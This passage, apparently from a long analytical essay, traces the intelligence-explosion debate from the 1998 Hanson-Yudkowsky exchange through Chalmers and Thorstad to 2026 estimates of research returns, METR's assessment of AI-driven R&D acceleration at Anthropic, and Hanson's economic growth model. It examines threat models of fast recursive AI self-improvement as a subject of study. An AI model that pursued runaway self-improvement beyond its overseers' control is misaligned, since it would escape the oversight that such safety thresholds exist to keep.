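More reasoned that cognitive scientists already had human-level intelligence and had not used it to create anything smarter, so he saw no reason why machines of the same level should do better. A machine might think much faster than one person, but a community of people can achieve much the same by dividing up the work. "Without fundamentally better ideas about intelligence", he argued, faster thinking would make no major difference. He granted that millions of very fast minds working together would bring impressively swift improvements, and that superintelligence, once achieved, should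 make the next advance easier. But he thought enormous improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

More's comparison leaves out that software is easier to copy and edit than a brain. A programmer can copy a program, change one part of it, run both versions and keep the better one, and a program could do the same, but cognitive scientists cannot do this with brains. They may therefore have failed to raise human intelligence as much because brains are hard to edit as because they lacked ideas.

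Dividing up work also can't fully replace speed, because some ideas have to wait for earlier ones. If the missing ideas about intelligence would take human researchers a century, minds that think a thousand times faster could do the same thinking in about five weeks. But as More noted, they would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. If ten years of that century were waiting time for experiments that nobody could speed up, the fast minds would need a little over ten years. On this reading, More's objection is strongest as a claim about experiments. His doubt about how fast institutions could absorb a superintelligence's work is a separate objection.

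### Yudkowsky's closed loop

In *Human AI to superhuman*, a reply on the Extropians list, Yudkowsky (1998) called More's doubt the best objection anyone had raised, because cognitive science could in principle answer it. He added, in More's favor, that all humans operate at roughly the same level of intelligence, and he allowed that every kind of mind might get stuck there.

But Yudkowsky did not think anyone had tested the case that mattered, a "seed AI" built to understand and rewrite its own code. Genes produce a brain that can learn, but the brain does not redesign itself as a seed AI would. He argued that by the time a seed AI matched people at everything, it would combine human-like abilities with a computer's speed and precision, and so would be a much better programmer than it needed to be to improve those abilities.

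Yudkowsky described a seed AI by three quantities. *Power* is the raw computing speed available, *optimization* is how efficiently the code uses it, and *intelligence* is what the program can do as a result. More intelligence lets the program write more efficient code, which frees computing power for more intelligence. If each gain is large enough to produce another of at least the same size, the process takes off. Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to get stuck for a time and then jump, probably from somewhere below human level to far above it. He thought it might stay at human level for some years, ten at most, if its computing power were just right.

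Hanson asked why an isolated seed AI should find "a very long stream of easy big win improvements", and what that expectation was based on, if not on other cases of growing intelligence. He argued that in those cases people make the easy, valuable improvements first, the whole economy improves together rather than one creature on its own, and most growth comes from accumulating many small gains.

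Yudkowsky replied that the cases differed in structure because in human evolution one thing optimizes another, whereas a seed AI optimizes itself. When pressed for his grounds, he answered, "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work".

Hanson denied that self-enhancement was new. He argued that although human genes had changed little in the past 50,000 years, cultures had changed themselves by changing what adults teach the young. He accepted that history contained breakthroughs, but saw them as changes in the rate of growth. The number of Cro-Magnons, early modern humans in Europe, did not multiply a hundredfold within a few years, for example. Yudkowsky replied that evolution had increased human intelligence, which had then increased culture and population but not intelligence itself.

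Hanson and Yudkowsky used the word "intelligence" for different things. Yudkowsky meant the ability of the brain or program itself. Hanson meant the ability to solve real problems, and thought its natural measure was the income a thinker could command. Societies have long used intelligence in Hanson's sense to produce more of it, so there is plenty of history to study. Nobody had ever done this with intelligence in Yudkowsky's sense, so history could neither support nor refute his forecast.

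### Big insights and small ones

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed partly about how AI research makes progress. Yudkowsky saw a handful of great insights among many useless failures. Hanson replied that if this were so, the insights would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood that page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. He added that Lenat himself had concluded from EURISKO that researchers had already found most of the big wins, and that progress now depended on collecting many small pieces of knowledge.

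Yudkowsky wrote down five insights in one sentence each. The insight behind neural networks was to capture a pattern in many small, trainable elements instead of programming it explicitly. He pointed out that the essential idea of general relativity fits into two sentences but takes years to understand. Lenat was wrong, since his later project Cyc, a large collection of common-sense knowledge, had failed all its major goals.

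Neural networks became the basis of modern AI, as Yudkowsky's list would suggest, but the work that followed fits Hanson's account. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes ideas that change the field as arriving years apart. Most progress in between is incremental, with researchers making something larger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again.

Hanson treated the importance of small improvements as a reason to doubt an explosion. John Clark, also on the list, asked what would happen if progress needed a billion small insights but the rate of discovering them rose astronomically. Hanson said he would first need to hear why the rate would rise that way. By 2026 AI systems had proved good at incremental work, so the question was no longer hypothetical. According to Anthropic, its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its own software in May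 of that year. The company also gives each new model the same program for training a small AI system and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

This weakens Hanson's third lesson, since an AI system that can make small improvements quickly enough does not need a stream of great insights. It does not answer his main objection, which was about whether ability rises faster than the difficulty of the next task. Every model in the test starts from the same code, so the results only show ability rising on a fixed task. People also still choose which problems to work on, so the loop Yudkowsky described is only partly closed.

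### An argument that went in circles

By 24 September, Hanson had translated Yudkowsky's account into equations in which each of the three quantities improves at a rate that depends on the current level of all three. He then asked why an explosion was plausible and not just one of many logical possibilities.

In *AI big wins*, Yudkowsky (1998) answered that a self-improving system's rate of improvement depends on its current level, which he wrote as y′ = f(y). He claimed that for any reasonable function f, the resulting curve is "either flat or sharp".

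This is not true. If f is constant, the curve is a straight line. If f(y) = y, it is an ordinary exponential, which is the formula Yudkowsky himself gave in the same message for technological progress at constant intelligence. The engineer whose steps get 2% harder also follows an equation of this kind, and its ability grows at a nearly constant pace. The shape of the curve therefore depends on the function f, which neither of them had measured, and closing the loop is not enough to determine it.

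Yudkowsky's better argument was that computers and brains work at such different speeds that it would be "a remarkable coincidence" if a machine's progress looked slow and steady to people. This shows a limit of Hanson's objection, which is about acceleration, not speed. If the 1% engineer's first step took an hour instead of a week, and every step were 1% harder, its ability would double about every three days, which people would find fast even though the steps never sped up. But people will build the first self-improving systems and do much of the work alongside them, so progress might move at human speeds for a while before it gets faster. Yudkowsky allowed that human programmers might produce a steady pace for a reason like this.

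On 25 September Hanson restated his objection most clearly. He imagined an AI with a list of ideas for improving itself, each of which either fails completely or makes it 10% better. As the AI improves, it can evaluate and carry out any idea more quickly. But it will try the easiest and most promising ideas first, so over time it must evaluate more ideas to find one that works, and each success takes more effort. Hanson asked why the AI's abilities should grow faster than the problems get harder.

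Yudkowsky replied, "Now _that's_ the kind of argument I wanted to hear!" Hanson, who had been arguing with him for almost three weeks, answered that he had given that argument in his first comment on Vinge.

Yudkowsky accepted that progress would slow down at any one level of intelligence, but he was concerned with the step from each level to the next. He compared these steps to climbing a ladder whose rungs lengthen the climber's arms. A climber who can reach each new rung goes all the way up, but one who cannot reach the next rung soon will probably never reach it. Yudkowsky added that each jump in intelligence would let the AI think of a new list of ideas. Hanson agreed, but replied that many familiar kinds of growth also produce new ideas and have rarely been faster than exponential.

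New lists of possible improvements might make difficulty rise more slowly for a mind that can rewrite itself than for a learner who cannot change. But the process will continue only if those lists contain enough easy improvements, and Yudkowsky did not estimate how many they would contain. Hanson had no example of a mind that could rewrite itself, so he could not show that it would run out of easy improvements as quickly as other learners do.

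### Hanson's demand for a published argument

Hanson had limited the symposium to Vinge's concept, hoping to get one explicit argument to discuss. Yudkowsky rejected this limit and said he was asking about "Earth's Singularity". In mid-September Hanson listed ten kinds of growth, from the evolution of the biosphere to the progress of particular learning programs, and asked which of them Yudkowsky would accept as relevant. Yudkowsky accepted none and added that the valid reasons for his hypothesis were accessible only to people with technical knowledge.

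Hanson replied that he had enough technical background to follow them. He asked why, if so many experts agreed, he could find no coherent, editorially reviewed analysis in favour of explosive growth. He also wanted precise meanings for "rapidly", "short time" and "self-sustaining". Yudkowsky could point mainly to his own web page, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, which described the design of a program nobody had built and which he had announced in *SITE* (1998) as about half complete.

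The closest thing Hanson could find to an argument about speed was a scenario on another of Yudkowsky's pages. In it, computers as capable as people take two years to double computer speed. The faster computers need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, so computing power becomes infinite after four years. Hanson objected that nobody would expect the doubling time to halve next year if twice as many people worked on computer hardware. Yudkowsky answered that the scenario illustrated positive feedback and was not a technical argument, and he agreed that it was not plausible as it stood.

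In fact, a journal had published an explicit model thirteen years earlier. Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of inductive inference, let c be the size of the computer science community, counting machines as well as people, and x the computing power a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the yearly spending on AI researchers, and time t is in years:

dc/dt = R · x

d(ln x)/dt = A · c

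In the first equation, the community grows faster as computers become cheaper, and in the second, the cost of computing falls faster as the community grows. Solomonoff chose A so that this cost would halve every four years if the community stayed at its original size. For any positive R, the community becomes infinite in a finite time. At R = 1, which is enough to buy a second community in the first year at starting prices, this takes 4.62 years. At R = 0.1 it takes 11.11 years, and at R = 0.01 it takes 21.51 years.

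Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity, and wrote that such results usually mean the equations are breaking down. But he still thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in about eleven years. His argument was more precise than anything in the 1998 exchange, but his second equation makes the assumption Hanson attacked, that doubling the number of researchers always halves the time needed to halve the cost of computing, no matter how many times it has already been halved. If each halving took twice as many researcher-years as the last, the infinity would disappear and growth would settle into a steady exponential.

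Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2008 in a longer debate, which was published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, in 2013. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky proposed formalising "return on investment curves" as the next step, so that each side could state which assumptions about growth it believed history had ruled out. Hanson had asked him for something close to this in 1998.

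## How the returns to AI research came to be measured

No one in the 1998 exchange measured whether a machine's ability would rise faster than the difficulty of improving it. Philosophers later stated this missing premise more precisely, and in the 2020s researchers began using the history of AI software to estimate whether it held. Since November 2026, some evidence has also come from inside a company that uses AI heavily in its own research.

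### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

The philosopher David Chalmers put Good's argument into a form that lets critics question each step separately. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used "AI" for a machine of human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argued from three premises:

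- There will be AI before long, which he read generously as within centuries.
- If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
- If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise holds only if there are no "defeaters", his term for anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create more intelligent ones, such as a disaster, a ban or a lack of interest.

Chalmers supported the second premise by arguing that people will probably build the first human-level machine by a method they can extend. Programmers can refine a learning algorithm and run it on better hardware, whereas parents cannot extend biological reproduction to have cleverer children at will. This partly answers More's doubt that human-level machines would quickly produce better minds, because if the method can be extended, building a more intelligent machine doesn't require a new theory of intelligence.

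For the third premise, the intelligence explosion, Chalmers supplied a thesis that Good had left out. He called it a proportionality thesis, and it holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence increases a hundredfold by the 49th generation. Chalmers also described how the thesis might fail. If a 10% gain leads to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain levels off at about 21%.

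Even if the thesis is true, it covers only how large each step is, not how long it takes. Forty-nine generations would take less than a year at one a week, but 49 years at one a year. Percentage increases in intelligence are also hard to interpret, since there is no agreed scale. Chalmers avoided this problem by restating the argument for any ability that amplifies itself and correlates with other abilities people care about.

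His evidence for the thesis was thin. He thought a 10% gain would, if anything, bring breakthroughs that made the next gain larger than 10%, and he cited Alan Turing as an example. He suggested that the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. But this is a single comparison, so it cannot show whether a second and a third step of the same size would have brought similar gains. Turing also worked just after the mathematics he needed had become available.

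Chalmers accepted that there might be obstacles. The space of possible minds might have a ceiling not far above humans, or returns might diminish. Machines might keep getting better at designing machines without becoming more intelligent in general. Or they might have the ability to design better machines and not use it. He took this last obstacle most seriously, especially the chance that people or machines would not want to continue. He nevertheless considered the failure of proportionality the most promising line for an opponent. Twenty-six contributions discussed his paper in a journal symposium, and in his 2012 reply Chalmers expressed "a mild disappointment" that none of them focused on that objection.

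### Yudkowsky's evidence and Thorstad's objections

Yudkowsky treated the same question as one of investment, asking how much additional thinking a mind gains when it uses its thinking to improve itself. In his 2013 report, he asked each side to write down its return curves and looked for evidence in the evolution of human ancestors, Moore's law and the progress of chess programs.

The evolutionary case is the most interesting because it concerns brains themselves. A large brain uses a lot of energy and makes birth dangerous, yet natural selection kept enlarging the brains of human ancestors for millions of years. Yudkowsky inferred that the benefits of a larger brain must have kept outweighing these drawbacks, so returns cannot have fallen steeply over that range. The inference is reasonable, but selection favours an advantage over rivals, so even a small absolute gain in ability could have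 outweighed serious drawbacks if it was enough to win every contest. The evidence also stops at the human level, where the disputed range begins.

The philosopher David Thorstad made the fullest recent case against the singularity hypothesis. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), he argued that it depends on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth. For machines to become orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans, their intelligence would have to grow at an accelerating rate for a long time, and Thorstad thought so strong a claim needed correspondingly strong evidence. He gave several reasons to expect that growth would not keep accelerating. Good ideas get harder to find, as economists have reported across the whole economy. One slow part of a process can hold up the rest. Energy, materials and the physics of chips impose limits. And exponential increases in computing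 power have often produced only linear gains in performance, much as in Vinge's half-serious Counterpoint to Moore's law.

The claim about linear gains is the easiest of these to answer because it depends on the scale. Each doubling of computing power adds a roughly constant number of points to a chess program's rating. The rating scale is logarithmic, so a lead of 400 points means expected odds of ten to one, and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one. The same progress is therefore linear in points and exponential in odds, and neither unit measures how useful the program would be at designing its successor. Physical limits are a better objection to infinite growth in intelligence than to superintelligence, because they could lie far above the human level.

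Thorstad also argued that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom had overcome the case for scepticism. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had expressed a system's rate of improvement as the effort applied to improving it divided by its resistance to improvement. He expected the effort to grow as the system began contributing to its own improvement. But an intelligence explosion requires this ratio to keep growing, and reasons why early improvements might be easy cannot establish that it would. Thorstad's criticism holds on this point, and is essentially the same as Hanson's. Both sides needed a measurement of how fast effort and resistance grow relative to each other.

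### Why the threshold is 1

Researchers now usually express that comparison as a single number, r, the returns to research effort. It is the number of times AI software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Efficiency is how much a fixed stock of computers can do, so it doubles if a new algorithm gets the same result with half the computing.

A simple model shows why the value 1 matters. Let A be the efficiency of the software and E the research effort per year, and suppose that

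growth rate of A = c · E^r / A

where c is a constant. Dividing by A makes difficulty rise in proportion to the level reached: once the software is twice as efficient, the same effort buys half the percentage growth. While people do the research, effort grows as companies hire. For growth to stay steady, E^r must rise exactly as fast as A, so each doubling of effort goes with r doublings of efficiency. Under steady growth, cumulative effort doubles as often as yearly effort, so this matches the definition.

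Now let AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same machines can run twice as many AI researchers, so effort doubles too. Putting A in place of E gives

growth rate of A = c · A^(r − 1)

If r is exactly 1, the exponent is zero and the growth rate stays constant. If r is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, an increase of about 15%. If r is 0.8, each doubling multiplies it by 2^(−0.2), a decrease of about 13%. The table shows four values of r, each starting with a doubling that takes six months.

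| r | Growth rate after each doubling | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13% slower | 21 months | 10 years |
| 1 | unchanged | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 15% faster | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
| 2 | twice as fast | 9 hours | 1 year |

If difficulty rises at a different rate, the percentages change but the threshold stays the same. For Hanson's engineer, r is 1 when each step is 1% harder than the last and 0.5 when each is 2% harder.

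Under this formula, research can have diminishing returns and still accelerate once it is fully automated. Suppose research effort has doubled every two years while efficiency has doubled every year. Ideas are getting harder to find, since each further percent of efficiency takes twice as much effort as it did two years before. Yet efficiency doubles twice for each doubling of effort, so r is 2, and the same research would accelerate sharply if fully automated. Hanson and Thorstad can therefore be right that improvements get harder, but to show that an explosion is unlikely they need the stronger claim that r is below 1.

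Early results may not be enough to estimate r. The first three doublings take about 16 months at r = 1.2 and 21 months at r = 0.8, and ordinary noise could hide that difference. The value of r may also change over time. Software for a fixed stock of computers has a maximum possible efficiency, so r must eventually fall below 1 as researchers approach it. A value above 1 today makes a period of acceleration likely under full automation, but how long it lasts depends on how far away that limit is.

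### Estimates from the history of software

In principle, researchers can estimate r for a field such as image recognition by counting how many times the computing needed for a given score has halved, then dividing by the number of times cumulative research input has doubled. Eth and Davidson (2025) at the research organisation Forethought took this approach in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion*. They concluded that an intelligence explosion driven by better software alone was plausible. They relied heavily on estimates published in 2024 by Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

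Researchers have now estimated the returns to research for three kinds of AI software, namely computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and reward) and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the estimates are very uncertain and their range includes values below that threshold.

Efficiency is easier to measure than research input, because researchers can rerun old methods and compare them. They estimate input from headcounts or numbers of published papers, but neither measure accounts for how good the researchers were, how much they worked on efficiency, or what companies did in secret. Suppose efficiency doubled six times while the number of researchers doubled five times, which gives an r of 1.2. If better tools and training meant that the true input had doubled seven and a half times, r would be 0.8, which implies a slowdown instead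 of acceleration.

In a second Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) examined what such values would lead to. They held computing power fixed and simulated the loop from the moment AI could do all AI research. The result depends on how much faster progress becomes at that moment, the value of r, and the distance to the limits of software. Their range for r was 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. If r is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale, the chance that it exceeds 1 is about 58%. They estimated a chance of about 60% that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten.

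These probabilities follow from the assumed ranges, which are partly guesswork. A LessWrong reader objected to Davidson and Houlden that half the inputs to a related estimate were guesses by five employees of AI companies, and worried that the formal presentation would make the result look better supported than it was. The warning about precision is fair, but the simulation is still more useful than the 1998 arguments because someone who rejects its conclusion can say which of the three numbers is wrong.

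### Whether scarce computers would block the loop

The derivation of the threshold depends on the assumption that doubling the amount of thinking doubles research effort. But AI researchers spend much of their time testing ideas, which requires computers. If the supply of computers stays fixed, a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run tests.

How much this matters depends on how well thought can replace experiments. Suppose the two count equally, so that effort is the square root of labour times the square root of computing power. Doubling the labour alone then raises effort by only 41%. In the automated loop, effort grows with the square root of A, and the formula becomes

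growth rate of A = c · A^(r/2 − 1)

The threshold for acceleration is now r = 2, which exposes a weakness in the historical estimates. Computing power and the number of researchers both grew over the years those estimates cover, so an r of 1.2 for the two together would fall well short of the threshold when only one of them can grow.

Eth and Davidson replied that better algorithms have in the past reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs, so a fixed stock of computers can run more experiments as the software improves. If the number of useful experiments doubles whenever efficiency doubles, both inputs grow with A and the threshold returns to 1.

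The remaining disagreement is about which experiments are useful. A researcher who can learn what is needed from small test models benefits fully from runs that need less computing power. But some algorithms only show their advantage in very large training runs, and others may not be discovered at smaller scales. If much of progress depends on such algorithms, a fixed stock of computers would slow the search however clever the researchers became. On the most pessimistic view, extra research labour is useless without extra computing power, just as extra drivers are useless without extra lorries. This view can be tested, because it implies that an AI company that sped up its researchers' thinking without a matching increase in computers would see almost no gain.

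### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews and examined benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

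METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Considering the other evidence as well, it judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3.

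The estimate depends on the method. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, which would explain the lower figure. The benchmarks also leave less and less room for better models to score higher, and success on tasks with clear answers may not carry over to work that lacks them.

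A single jump could also look like acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at released models can argue that Claude Mythos was a one-off step and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Anthropic's unreleased models make that argument hard to maintain, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But people outside the company cannot test those models, which makes the best data for telling a jump from a trend hard to check.

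METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to make a model. It guessed that AI's own contribution accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors had probably influenced its start in late 2025. Such factors seem to have sped up progress before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted competing curves to four measures of capability and tested each curve on data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A good idea like this can speed up progress for a while without AI contributing to AI research.

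Most of the evidence for the 80% is secret. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers go faster. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss and acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The figures behind the doubled pace are partly public, but readers have to rely largely on METR's judgement about its cause.

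### From a faster pace to a value of r

A doubled pace of progress is not enough to calculate r, because r compares output with input and the pace measures only output. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimated the input in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). A model's capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and computing power for experiments count equally, labour must then rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. After months of faster progress, the easy ideas are also running out sooner, so Cotra settled on a very uncertain figure of about ten times. Staff at Anthropic informally reported a gain of about twelve times.

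On these figures, a tenfold increase in research labour has doubled the pace of progress. Hanson had argued that better tools made chip engineers much more productive without making chips improve any faster, and the evidence from Anthropic partly fits that pattern. The pace there does seem to have risen, but most of the extra labour went into overcoming scarce computing power and harder problems. The value of r cannot be determined from these figures, because Cotra assumed diminishing returns to reach the tenfold figure and the staff reports are impressions.

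The pace can also double when r is below 1. In the first formula above, tripling effort once multiplies growth by 3^r, which is about 2.4 at r = 0.8. The gain then fades as the software improves and the next steps get harder, unless effort keeps rising faster than it used to. It can do so for now because AI systems take over more of the work each month. Once they do all of it, only better software can add to the effort, and r determines whether growth speeds up or slows down. According to METR, AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". So the loop that r describes has not yet closed at Anthropic.

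Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separated the loop into three links to see which ones the new evidence affected. A better model supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces a better model. He concluded that the first link was much stronger than he had thought, since a moderate gain in capability had brought a large gain in labour. The last was only a little stronger. Effort had produced slightly more progress than past experience suggested, because some recent improvements, such as those in reinforcement learning, were easier to find than expected.

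A shortage of computing power might stop extra labour from increasing total research effort. In the strictest version of this bottleneck view, labour and computing power have to grow together. Davidson argued that this version is wrong, because a company could not then have doubled its pace through extra labour. The argument is sound if METR was right to attribute the speed-up to AI. It does not rule out a milder version, in which computing power becomes a limit later, and which Davidson had always found more plausible. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

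Davidson came to expect full automation of AI research much sooner, but he thought it only moderately more likely than before that progress would keep accelerating afterwards. He thought that question "still could go either way". He added that full automation would probably make progress two to three times as fast even if progress never accelerated further.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group with its own model of AI progress, drew a stronger conclusion less than three months after last updating its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's figures to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They all now expected AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers sometime in 2027,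 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

The surprise is good evidence that the old model was wrong, and it shows that even people who expected rapid progress underestimated how soon AI would speed up research. It is less clear what should replace the model. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for its failure but could not reach strong conclusions, and r depends on which explanation is right. If AI only became useful at a lower level of capability than they had assumed, the forecast dates move earlier and r stays the same, but if each unit of research effort produces more progress than they had assumed, r is higher.

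### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic had already written a test for acceleration into its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a company relying on benchmarks can wait too long, because the research behind a faster trend is finished by the time benchmarks show it. The policy therefore applies if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, defined as two years of progress at the baseline rate in a single year. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration. This last condition is close to a claim about r, but it could also be true for a time merely because AI was taking over more of the work.

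In August, Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) partly disagreed, calling it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, the figures in the private version of the report implied a factor of 1.97, and that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold. METR's uncertainty is too wide for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to be scientifically meaningful, but the policy needs a specific threshold.

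Anthropic changed its position on 10 November in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its planned sale of shares. It had now determined that it met the threshold, based on its general pace of progress and its expectations for future models, not on the observed performance of current ones. The day before, in its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the safety report's assessment covers a single model, while the filing's covers the direction of the company's research.

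The determination is thus a forecast rather than a measurement of accelerating returns. The people who made it had the best data, and they had reasons to be cautious in either direction. A safety policy encourages early warning, while investors might welcome news of rapid progress or fear the restrictions that follow. The filing does not identify the future models or give a size or date for the expected acceleration, and METR saw the company's forecasts but could not publish them.

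## Hanson's economic model of explosive growth

Faster AI research would not necessarily speed up the world economy, because factories, power lines and trained staff also have to improve, and someone has to pay for them. Three months before the Vinge symposium, Hanson (1998) asked in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* what it would take for the whole economy to grow as fast as computing power. Computing power had doubled about every two years for half a century, while consumption per person had doubled about every 35 years. He concluded that such growth was possible in principle, but that no single technology was likely to cause it.

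### Why the worst project matters

Hanson used "capital" to mean anything that helps make things people want, including machines, skills and knowledge. People can use capital to produce goods for themselves now or to make more capital. Possible investment projects can be ranked from best to worst. Investors work down the ranking until the next project pays too little to be worth the wait, and the last project they accept sets the market rate of return.

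Hanson's model gives the economy two regimes. While good projects are scarce, people respond to better technology mainly by saving more, and the rate of return stays much the same. Once savings approach their limit, better technology raises the rate of return instead, and growth can become very fast.

Hanson argued that a technology which improves only the best projects may not raise growth at all, because investors race one another to start them. A project might earn 50% a year if everyone waited until the market was ripe. But one company starts a little early to beat its rivals, and another starts earlier still, until the winner expects no more than the ordinary market return. He gave the example of the contest to supply the dominant personal computer operating system, which Microsoft won. To raise growth much, a technology has to improve the worst project anyone undertakes, so it has to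 be useful almost everywhere.

Bottlenecks make explosive growth difficult. Most production needs land, energy, machines, several kinds of skilled labour, distribution and official approval, and a huge improvement in one of them usually raises output only slightly. Hanson thought that even free electricity generation would have little effect at first, since most of what consumers pay covers delivery. Computers were getting cheaper very quickly, but nobody could cut the cost of training people in both computers and a particular line of business nearly as fast.

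### The four equations

Hanson turns this into a small model in his technical appendix. The r in the model is a rate of return and is unrelated to the returns to research effort in the debate about AI software.

- **r = p + a·g.** Investors require a return r. It rises with p, the rate at which people discount the future, and with g, the growth of consumption per person. People who expect to be much richer next year see little reason to save now, and a measures how strongly they feel this.
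- **r = i·A.** A is the total yearly return on the worst project, including benefits to other people. The investor receives only a fraction i of it.
- **g + n = s·A.** Total growth, including population growth n, equals the share s of capital that people devote to making more capital, multiplied by the return.
- **A = A(s).** Technology determines how good the worst project is when people save a share s.

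He set a at 1 and p at 3% a year, and justified both by natural selection. A child shares half a parent's genes, so parents should value resources for a child a generation from now half as much as resources today. At 3% a year, a value halves in about 23 years.

The first two equations give A = (p + a·g)/i. Substituting this into the third gives g + n = s·(p + a·g)/i, and solving for g gives

g = (s·p − i·n)/(i − a·s)

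For 1995, Hanson used population growth of 1.4%, a savings share of 34% and, "somewhat arbitrarily", an investor's share of 50%. The numerator is then 0.0102 − 0.0070 = 0.0032 and the denominator is 0.16, so growth is 2% a year, which matches his table of historical estimates. The formula for g printed in his paper, s·(p − n)/(i − a·s), gives 3.4% and is evidently a mistake.

Growth becomes explosive as the bottom line approaches zero, which happens here as savings approach 50%. The last column shows the year savings would reach each level if they kept rising at their pace since 1825.

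| Share saved (s) | Return on worst project (A) | Investors' return (r) | Growth per person (g) | Doubling time | Year on trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 10% | 5% | 2% | 35 years | 1995 |
| 40% | 16% | 8% | 5% | 14 years | 2055 |
| 45% | 32% | 16% | 13% | 5 years | 2105 |
| 49% | 160% | 80% | 77% | 11 months | 2145 |

Savings hardly change between the last two rows, but the return on the worst project anyone funds has to rise fivefold. At 160% a year, that project, perhaps refitting a struggling shop, must repay its cost in under eight months, counting the benefits to other people. Explosive growth also requires investments to benefit outsiders on balance. If they did net harm, i would exceed 1, and growth would not be explosive even if people saved everything.

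The model is useful for showing how much a technology would have to achieve, but not whether any technology will achieve it, because Hanson left A(s), which contains everything about technology, unspecified. It also assumes that savers keep the preferences evolution gave them. A fund run by patient machines, or a government that reinvested most of its income, might accept a return much lower than 80% in a fast-growing economy.

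### The date of about 2150

Hanson found that the ratio s/i had risen from 13% in 1750 to 34% in 1825, 50% in 1905 and 68% in 1995. If the rise continued, the ratio would reach nearly 100% around 2150, at which point growth would explode. He called this outcome "possible, though not obvious".

Hanson's evidence is limited. He had only four dates, his data for 1750 covered two countries, and he called the growth estimate for that year very crude. He also calculated the ratio from growth rates, using his model's formula (g + n)/(p + a·g), rather than observing it directly. A rising ratio is therefore just another way of describing growth that had sped up since 1750.

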